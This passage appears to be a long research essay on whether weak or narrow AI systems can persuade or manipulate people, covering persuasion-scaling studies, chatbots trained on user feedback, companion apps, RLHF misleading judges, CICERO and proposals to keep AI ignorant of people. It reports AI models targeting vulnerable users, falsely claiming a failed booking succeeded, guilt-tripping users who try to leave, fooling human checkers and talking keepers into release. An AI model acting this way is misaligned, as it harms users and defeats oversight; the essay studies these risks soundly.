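persuasive effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether it goes from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 150 to 300 billion. The second doubling takes 150 times as many extra parameters for the same gain, so returns diminish sharply.

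Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the best models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their formula suggests a larger gap, since a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the average effect. But when they compared individual models, some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two largest.

The smallest models were probably less persuasive because they often failed to do the task at all. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they accounted for these scores, a model's size no longer significantly predicted its persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If the explanation is right, then to persuade people a model mostly needs to write a coherent argument for its assigned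 side, which the largest models already did perfectly.

Small models may still be worse at following instructions about how to persuade. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request.

### Persuasion in conversation

In the British experiments in which personalising conversations added little, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also compared language models of many sizes and several ways of making them more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that talking to a model about a political issue changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

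| What changed | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to Llama models | 2.3 |
| The same kind of program, added to companies' own chatbots | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

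Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but how a company trained its model could matter more than size. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger.

The program in the third row is a reward model, like those developers use to predict human approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

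Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the experiment doesn't show that a small model can reach that level by itself, because the reward model that chose between its replies was a specially trained copy of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their factual claims were accurate. Adding the reward model to the Llama models lowered their accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was 13 points less accurate than the older one. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

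The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. If false claims are a by-product, a weak model's mistakes may not make it much less persuasive. About 30% of the small Llama model's claims were wrong, roughly the same share as for GPT-4.5 in the same experiment.

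### Has the frontier pulled away?

The best models are now more persuasive than people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. The models beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

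In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 7 pence, both compared with a chat about something else.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and reply length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

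These results don't show whether the best models have become much more persuasive than small ones, because the researchers tested no small models. The 2026 models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with about 12 for the newer GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. That difference looks small, although the issues and control groups were different. Small models can also write a lot of text quickly. They may be worse at finding claims that answer a particular person's objection, but the experiments didn't measure this separately.

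### How training singles out a few users

A company can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of this training on Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs, theft or violence. Only some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

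The training repeated four steps.

1. The chatbot received a description of a user, with hints about their character, and a message from them.
2. It wrote a reply. Because language models choose words partly at random, some replies were slightly more encouraging than others.
3. The simulated user gave the reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. The training procedure made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

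At first the chatbot almost always gave sensible advice. But when it happened to be a little more indulgent with a gameable user, the user gave the reply a thumbs up, so the next version was more indulgent. Within a few rounds it was encouraging such users to do things its earlier training had taught it to discourage.

The harm becomes targeted because training rewards approval, and a chatbot gets more approval by treating users differently. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sensible advice. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice gets 98 thumbs up, one that always encourages gets 2, and one that uses the hints to tell the two groups apart gets all 100. Training therefore favours the third chatbot, even though nobody asked for it. In the experiment, with 2% of users gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved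 well with almost everyone else.

Williams and colleagues got the same result when no description called a user gullible and the groups differed in other ways. The chatbot was small, but the problem also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in some settings the chatbot still learned to do harm from the borderline cases that got through.

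In another setting, the filter led to subtler manipulation. Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to falsely tell them that the booking had succeeded, while with the filter it learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This is expected because the model mostly behaves well when a test contains none of the hints.

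The experiment used simulated users, who may reward things that real users wouldn't. But a milder version of the problem has occurred with a strong model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

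### Flattery and company

Flattery takes little skill, because a user's message often reveals what they want to hear. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained already tended to agree with users' politics, and after training it agreed with even extreme views. But Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat users' opinions back to them.

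Weak models can also keep people engaged. In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues described tests on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, which ran on a model with 6 billion parameters. They trained a second program to predict which replies would keep users talking and used it to choose among several candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back.

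*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion chatbot apps respond when a user tries to leave, using 200 conversations per app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to delay the user. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai, and was 26.5% for Character.AI.

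The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to improve users' wellbeing, never did this, so companies can evidently build companion chatbots that let people leave. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended the appeals or whether the chatbots picked them up from fiction, user-written characters or training for engagement.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, then choose a goodbye and send it. The chatbot replied with one of six fixed messages. People who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who were told the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 16 times as many messages. Messages that used guilt, pressure or imaginary restraint kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

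People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. Of those who kept writing after getting a manipulative message, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. One offered to talk again that evening.

A minute of someone's time is a small loss, and participants were paid. A single prewritten sentence produced the effect, and a program as weak as ELIZA could have sent it in 1966. A stronger model may be better at continuing the conversation afterwards, but the experiment did not compare models.

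In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Messages published with the case and by *The New York Times* show that he had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a fictional character. He had told it that he was thinking about suicide, and in one exchange it had told him not to hurt himself. He and the chatbot exchanged affectionate messages just before he died.

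The messages show that he was attached to the chatbot and that it stayed in character when he was in danger, but not that he would have lived without it or that training for engagement produced its replies. No court decided either question, because Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

In 2023 the widow of a Belgian man blamed his suicide on six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The evidence is thin, since it consists mainly of her account and messages she showed to the newspaper *La Libre*. But the case suggests that a chatbot can become important to a vulnerable person even if its model is not among the strongest of its time.

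### Convincing people who check the answer

People whose job is to find mistakes should be harder to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers then trained both using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards meant to stand in for human approval.

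Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged answers from before and after this training, and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew how to program judged the programs, and had ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
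|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, general preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models barely became more accurate, but judges approved their work more often. In the first reading test, which had two possible answers, the judges did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented quotations, and the programming model to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people usually tried.

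The results are less alarming than they look, because the training was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers didn't see the passage at all. The model could hardly learn to be right, so it learned to sound right. (Micah Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiment with Williams.)

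When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They repeated the training only for the reading task with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the tests with human judges. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problems, which is less serious but may still have mattered. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the scoring program's input, because human judges often have too little time or information as well.

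The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the finding that judges accepted more wrong answers from a small model after training. The judges were educated people in a hurry, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak model could fool a specialist who had a whole day. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare small models with large ones.

### A small model with a planner

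CICERO, which Meta released in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It combined a separate planning program with a modest language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which Meta trained further on more than 40,000 games between people. In an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

As Meta explains, CICERO first predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation, and also what the others expected CICERO to do. It then adjusted these predictions with a method called piKL. Suppose τ(a) is the first estimate of how likely a player is to choose move a, and Q(a) is how much that move would benefit the player. The adjusted probability is proportional to

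τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. If Germany's estimated chance of attacking, based on the conversation, is 20%, but attacking would be worth one unit more to Germany than holding still, then with λ = 1 the estimate rises to about 40%. CICERO repeated this for all the players, since each player's best move depends on what the others do. It then chose its own moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. CICERO explicitly modeled what people intend and expect, but only for moves on a board.

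Researchers disagree about whether CICERO deceived people. Meta's researchers based its messages on moves it planned to make, and described it as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, accuses it of "premeditated deception". In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England while promising England protection. In another, it explained an absence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.

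*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players broke promises in 24 new games of Diplomacy, using a program that looked for messages in which a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it. The program flagged 0.8% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. But only about half of its flags were correct, and it couldn't recognise a false promise of a general alliance. People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, though they were very bad at spotting lies.

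Both sides can be partly right. The examples still count even if the rates are low. A program that accurately reports its current plan can still break a promise if it makes a new plan a minute later, and the player who relied on that promise loses territory just as if the program had given a false report.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, although copies of it filled 59% of the seats, so about 14 wins would be expected by chance. Its strength came mainly from the planner, and it wasn't especially persuasive. When CICERO suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person made it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. In games between copies of CICERO, being able to communicate made little difference to the score, while playing as France instead of Russia made a large one.

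CICERO's developers acknowledged that it evaluated its messages only for the current turn and did not plan how they might affect a relationship later in the game. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their small chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. With better training methods, a weak model might still learn to manipulate someone over a longer period. A person can also do the long-term planning, as a fraudster does when he decides whom to contact and when to ask for money, and leave only the messages to the model.

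## Would a system kept ignorant of people be unable to manipulate them?

The feed rankers, the companion chatbots and CICERO all learned from records of what people do or write. A developer could keep such records away from a system, for example by training it only on chemistry and never letting it talk to anyone. The claim that narrow systems are harmless is strongest for a system like this, because its developer has deliberately limited what it can learn about people. Safety researchers have mostly discussed this approach as a way to control AI that is much more capable than people.

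### From sealed worlds to science-only AI

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered running a superhuman AI inside a simulated world with no way out. He pointed out that an AI that understood human psychology could work out how to talk its keepers into releasing it. So the keepers would have to stop information getting in as well as out. They couldn't talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they would have to avoid quirks in the simulation that might hint at its designers. Chalmers concluded that nobody could confine a vastly superhuman AI this way, though he was more hopeful about early systems. He also concluded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because nobody could then observe the AI.

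In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called limiting an AI's abilities or information "stunting." According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, it may be hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful. Bostrom imagined an AI that knows only facts about peptide chemistry. A superintelligence might infer from the choice of facts what instruments chemists have, and even something about the brains and societies that produced the research. He therefore advised against relying on withholding information as the main safeguard.

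Both arguments depend on the AI having extraordinary powers of inference. A program that predicts how peptides fold won't deduce human vanity from its training data. Withholding information about people should therefore work better with today's narrow, weak systems than with the systems Chalmers and Bostrom had in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a former website that explained ideas in AI safety, is more selective. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out commands. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines extremely well, but its designers would stop it from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail. For instance, it might model its programmers' intentions, but too crudely to manipulate them.

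Arbital outlines two possible designs for a genie. One would detect when a problem was becoming one about minds and switch to an approved model. The other would use only known methods and would not improve itself, and its designers would limit its ability to model people. The first design needs a reliable detector, which must also catch models of things people merely influence, such as traffic or prices. Human monitors might not keep up if the genie needed a new decision every second.

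Even a working detector might not prevent exploitation. Shannon's penny-matching machine won against people without modelling their minds. If the approved models include behaviour predictors like Shannon's, a genie that gets feedback from people could exploit their habits.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed limiting an AI system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This "STEM AI" would work on problems such as protein folding and would not model people. Hubinger suggested that avoiding models of people could also make the system less likely to develop its own goals, since a system that models agents such as humans may be more likely to become an agent itself.

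### Two reasons to avoid human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar (then at DeepMind) and Scott Garrabrant (then at MIRI), makes the fullest case for deliberately keeping a system ignorant of people. Their first reason is that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system hasn't learned what the checkers like.

One example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from invented cities, including some strange ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. If the AI knows only about transit, the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI has also learned what people approve of, a design may look good because the AI tailored it to win their approval.

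Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 200 are good. The judges approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, or 180 good designs and 80 bad ones, so 69% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned to please the judges, so that they approve 80% of the bad designs. They approve 640 bad designs along with the 180 good ones, and only 22% of the approved designs are good. Since 20% of all the designs are good, the city now learns almost nothing from the judges' approval.

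A second check helps if the AI hasn't learned to pass it. The city might simulate a week of traffic, for example. Suppose this test also passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judges'.

| | AI that knows only transit | AI that has learned to please |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs the judges approve | 180 | 180 |
| Bad designs the judges approve | 80 | 640 |
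| Share of approved designs that are good | 69% | 22% |
| Share that are good after the traffic test | 95% | 72% |

The benefit disappears if developers also train the AI on the traffic test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Their second reason is that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes its overseers will make needs only a small change, perhaps a programming error, to start using those predictions against them. For example, Dezfouli and colleagues' two trustees, one exploitative and one fair, differed only in their objective.

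OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2019 while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters would dislike. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. With the same bug, a program trained to fold proteins would just have folded them badly. The researchers were asleep during training and found the failure only after it had finished, though they noticed it as soon as they looked. An error that made a model subtly manipulative would be harder to spot.

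### Leaks, selection and usefulness

Kumar and Garrabrant raise most of the objections to this approach in their own essay. One is that tasks and data contain facts about people even when nobody puts them there on purpose. Puzzles reflect the interests of whoever wrote them, and an AI that designs a transit system needs some idea of when passengers travel and how far they will walk.

The aim is to avoid particular dangers, not to remove every trace of humanity. Taken to the extreme, this objection would rule out everything except fundamental physics, because almost any useful concept reflects human purposes. An hourly count of passengers is a human model in the broad sense, but it doesn't help an AI mislead the officials who approve its plans. For an independent audit, the AI mainly has to be ignorant of its judges. Passengers would need separate protection, because an AI whose objective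 is to sell tickets could learn to exploit them from the same counts.

Developers can also select for deception by accident. If they discard every version of the AI whose designs look bad, the version they keep may just be one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but argue that the pressure is much weaker than when human approval is part of the training. In the transit example, developers who rebuild the AI from scratch until a design passes will end up with a bad design 31% of the time, compared with 78% for the AI that has learned to please. The risk grows if they instead patch only the flaws they notice, because more and more of the remaining flaws will be ones they can't notice.

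Approval during training is a stronger pressure because it acts on the system repeatedly. The robot hand that fooled its judges learned to do so from their approval, although it started with no knowledge of them. Leaving psychology out of a system's data therefore gives little protection if people then score its outputs thousands of times.

A more practical objection is that a system ignorant of people may not be much use. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argues that each yes-or-no fact about what people want halves the number of things a system might do, so 20 such facts can narrow a million possibilities to about one. A system with enough of these facts to be helpful at most tasks would understand people well.

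Some valuable tasks need very few such facts. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. Hubinger thinks that purely scientific systems could produce huge economic benefits and help cure major diseases. However, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also points out that such systems couldn't help researchers make other AI systems do what people want, because that requires thinking about people. They might even speed up the development of dangerous AI without making it safer.

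*Superintelligence 13* notes that a less careful developer's unrestricted AI could overtake a restricted one. A sceptical comment on the page about behaviorist genies says it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. General language models trained on human writing reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, even though mathematics seems an ideal subject for an AI that knows nothing about people.

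### What a system learns from its overseers

By the time Garrabrant and Shah debated the approach in 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He worried less that a system would slip from modelling people into manipulating them than that an overseer couldn't tell which it was doing. He thought that with years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or people, but he had no hope of telling whether it models its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. If an AI isn't supposed to think about people at all, an overseer can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning.

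Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. An AI that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if people supervise it, whereas an AI that sells things has to learn about customers.

Garrabrant answered that the kind of supervision matters too. Suppose an AI designs a transistor and a machine measures how fast it switches. The score contains almost no information about people. But if engineers also read the AI's reasoning and reward the steps they find sensible, the scores reflect what those engineers find convincing, and the AI can learn that. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system and by perhaps 1% in a sales system, though he said he had made up the first number.

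When developers judge a scientific AI only by its results, it learns little about them, but it may reach those results by strange methods that nobody has examined. Judging its reasoning as well lets them catch bad methods, but also teaches it what satisfies them. Garrabrant thought the two risks were too different to compare directly and wanted research on both. Shah thought close supervision was far more likely to work, and that useful general reasoning would be very hard to develop without learning from people.

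Shah agreed that ignorance could protect people from a system somewhat more capable than they are, because it would lack the knowledge needed to trick them. He worried more about much more capable systems, which might learn about people quickly once they had a reason to. He also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. That advice is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of Garrabrant's case, because it concerns what a system is rewarded for as well as what it knows.

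### Deleting a subject from the training data

These debates took place before anyone had tried very hard to make a language model ignorant of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a second program to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

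The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the missing subject, but their other abilities did not measurably decline. They still lacked the knowledge after researchers tried to undo the filtering by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of material. However, the models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed.

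Later results vary. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its filter lowered a model's score on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge by deleting words and phrases instead of whole documents. Its largest filtered model did about as poorly at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

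Hacking ability has been harder to remove. The Chinese company Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, but it still did far better than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Hacking ability was probably harder to remove because hacking consists largely of programming and patient problem-solving, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at. Moonshot's model and methods also differed from the others in many ways, so the subject matter may not be the only reason.

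### Why psychology is harder to filter

Information about psychology is probably harder to remove from training data than information about biological weapons or hacking. Dangerous biology uses distinctive words and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can find it. A filter could remove psychology textbooks in the same way, but it would miss a sentence such as "She said she was fine and shut the door", which contains no technical terms but shows that people hide their feelings. Novels, product reviews, emails and forum arguments are full of such sentences. A developer who removed all of this text would be left with little except code, equations and measurements.

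Sahin and colleagues found an overlap between tracking beliefs and tracking variables in code. Even a model trained only on code might therefore develop some of the mechanisms for reasoning about beliefs, though nobody has tested this.

Exploiting people also takes much less knowledge than making a weapon. Someone making a weapon has to get many steps right, so a gap in a model's knowledge may stop them, but a system that exploits people may need only one regularity in their behaviour, as the notification app did. Filtering the training data also doesn't prevent a system from learning from its users later, and they may reveal more about their fears to a chatbot than it could learn from any textbook.

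Starting without human data is more reliable than deleting it. A Go program can learn entirely by playing against itself, and Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such a system can stay ignorant of people as long as nobody connects it to them. The approach suits board games, simulated physics and some engineering, but not chatbots, which have to understand what their users write.

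### A scientist with no goals

Recent proposals for safer scientific AI rely less on ignorance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, wants to remove a system's goals but leave its knowledge of people in place. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts: one generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no aims in the world and would not act by itself. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

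An ordinary language model learns to continue texts as a person might. If it reads an advertisement for a wrinkle cream, it learns to write more advertisements. A Scientist AI would try to explain the advertisement, and might conclude that the cream probably doesn't work and that the seller wants money. This requires a model of motives, so a Scientist AI is nearly the opposite of a behaviorist genie. Bengio has compared a Scientist AI to a psychologist who can understand and predict bad behaviour without behaving badly.

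If the design works, the system would have no reason to use what it knows about people against them. But even without goals, a system scored on accuracy can score better by making people more predictable, like Krueger and colleagues' recommender. A Scientist AI's training must therefore not reward it for the effects of its own answers. One way to do this is to have it predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That is harder once people use the system every day and their behaviour becomes part of its next training data.

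People could also misuse a system with no goals. A fraudster might ask which of three letters a recently widowed man is most likely to answer, and an accurate system would give the right probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A similar check could block the fraudster's question, but a system kept ignorant of people couldn't do the checking, because it would need to know something about grief and fraud to recognize the harm.

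## Could exploitation by narrow systems cause a catastrophe?

Keeping a system ignorant of people can make it much less useful, so we need to know how much harm this would prevent. Someone who thinks narrow systems are harmless can concede that they exploit people but argue that the losses stay small, such as a few pennies or minutes.

A catastrophe here means a disaster that kills millions of people or that a society can't recover from, such as a permanent dictatorship. Exploitation might cause one if enough small harms added up, if people lost the ability to reason and act together, or if someone used narrow systems to gain power.

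### Small harms, large numbers

If a feed takes ten unwanted minutes a day from a billion people, it takes about 7 million years of human time each year. Philosophers disagree about whether such a total can be as bad as a severe harm to a few people. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that it would be wrong to leave a man in agony to spare millions of television viewers an interruption. On that view, the lost minutes don't become a catastrophe however many people lose them.

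But harm from exploitation is rarely spread so evenly. Betting companies, for example, make most of their money from a small share of their customers. If an app with 3 billion users seriously harmed only one in 100,000, that would be 30,000 people, and almost everyone else might think the app harmless. Nobody has established such a rate for any feed or chatbot, but harm on that scale would be grave by ordinary standards.

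Tobacco shows that a product without any intelligence can exploit a weakness and kill millions. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, many of whom kept smoking because they were addicted to nicotine. However, cigarettes kill by damaging the body, and there is no evidence that feeds or chatbots cause deaths on anything like that scale.

### Chollet's loop

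In March 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, François Chollet argued on Twitter that a company could steer whole populations with fairly simple AI. He was criticising Facebook, a competitor of Google, where he was then a researcher. According to National Herald's *Google staffer's Twitter appeal to not help Facebook's scary AI research*, which reproduces the thread, he reasoned that Facebook can both measure what people do and control what they see. It can therefore apply reinforcement learning to people by observing them, changing what they see, and repeating this until they hold the desired opinions.

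Chollet added that the human mind has weaknesses that "never get patched", and that controlling a population doesn't "necessarily require very advanced AI". He thought it hadn't happened yet because the AI wasn't yet good enough. He wrote that until 2015, all ad targeting ran on logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

Chollet did not believe in runaway AI. A few months earlier he had published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responded to it. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*), he said that when one part of a complicated system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

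The same reasoning can be used against his fears about Facebook. Better algorithms may run into other limits, such as how much attention people give and whom they trust. Feedback is another likely bottleneck. A click takes seconds, but a change in someone's politics may take months and have many other causes, so an algorithm would have far fewer useful trials to learn from.

Chollet also overstated what Facebook had already done when he wrote that its experiments had controlled users' moods. In the best-known one, published in 2014, Facebook reduced the number of cheerful posts in some users' feeds, and those users then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand.

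Feeds now run on much better AI, but their measured effects on opinions are still mostly small. This doesn't refute Chollet, because companies generally train feeds to increase engagement rather than to spread a particular opinion. In the 2019 interview, he said the algorithms had no explicit political goal, but that a totalitarian government could give them one.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

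*Persuasion Tools* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo researched at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers how such tools could damage a society without anyone controlling it. His examples include software that tests which messages work, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise people on how to persuade others. A chatbot not capable enough to hold a good conversation might still be a useful coach.

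Kokotajlo expects political and religious movements to use these tools to convert outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so they would get better tools and grow further. The likely result is fewer, stronger movements whose members are harder to persuade with evidence. One reader suggested that the number of movements might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo accepted that this might be a better way to put it.

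Small advantages could matter because they compound. Suppose an AI tool makes a movement's message spread 10% more than a rival's in each round of sharing. After 24 rounds, the message would be reaching about ten times as many new people per round as the rival's (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). In practice, the gap would stop growing when the movement ran out of new people to reach or its rival copied the tool.

A divided society would also be worse at handling other dangers. In an epidemic, for instance, good medical advice saves fewer lives if half the population rejects it because of who gave it. Persuasion tools could therefore make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly.

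Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected progress to be "gradual and slow". He thought defences would improve too, so people's collective ability to find the truth would get worse, but not massively. He gave about a 5% chance that this problem is more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want.

A reader asked why the essay was subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" when it seemed to be about a risk factor or about some people gaining power over others. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect". He still thought it could fit an odd case in which people used a tool on themselves until they held inhuman values and then conquered everyone else, though even then people would do all the planning.

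### One person in 1,000

If 100 million people see a message that changes the mind of one person in 1,000, it changes 100,000 minds. That could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Bocconi University makes a similar point about persuasion by language models, noting that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections.

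But this calculation leaves out a lot, including the fact that effects fade. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI models with expert persuaders, only about 15% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, 15,000 of the 100,000 would still hold the new view. If a rival campaign moved 80% as many people in the opposite direction, the net gain would be 3,000. Some of those 3,000 may have changed only what they say, since Burtell and Woodside (2023) note that people can appear persuaded without lasting change in their behaviour.

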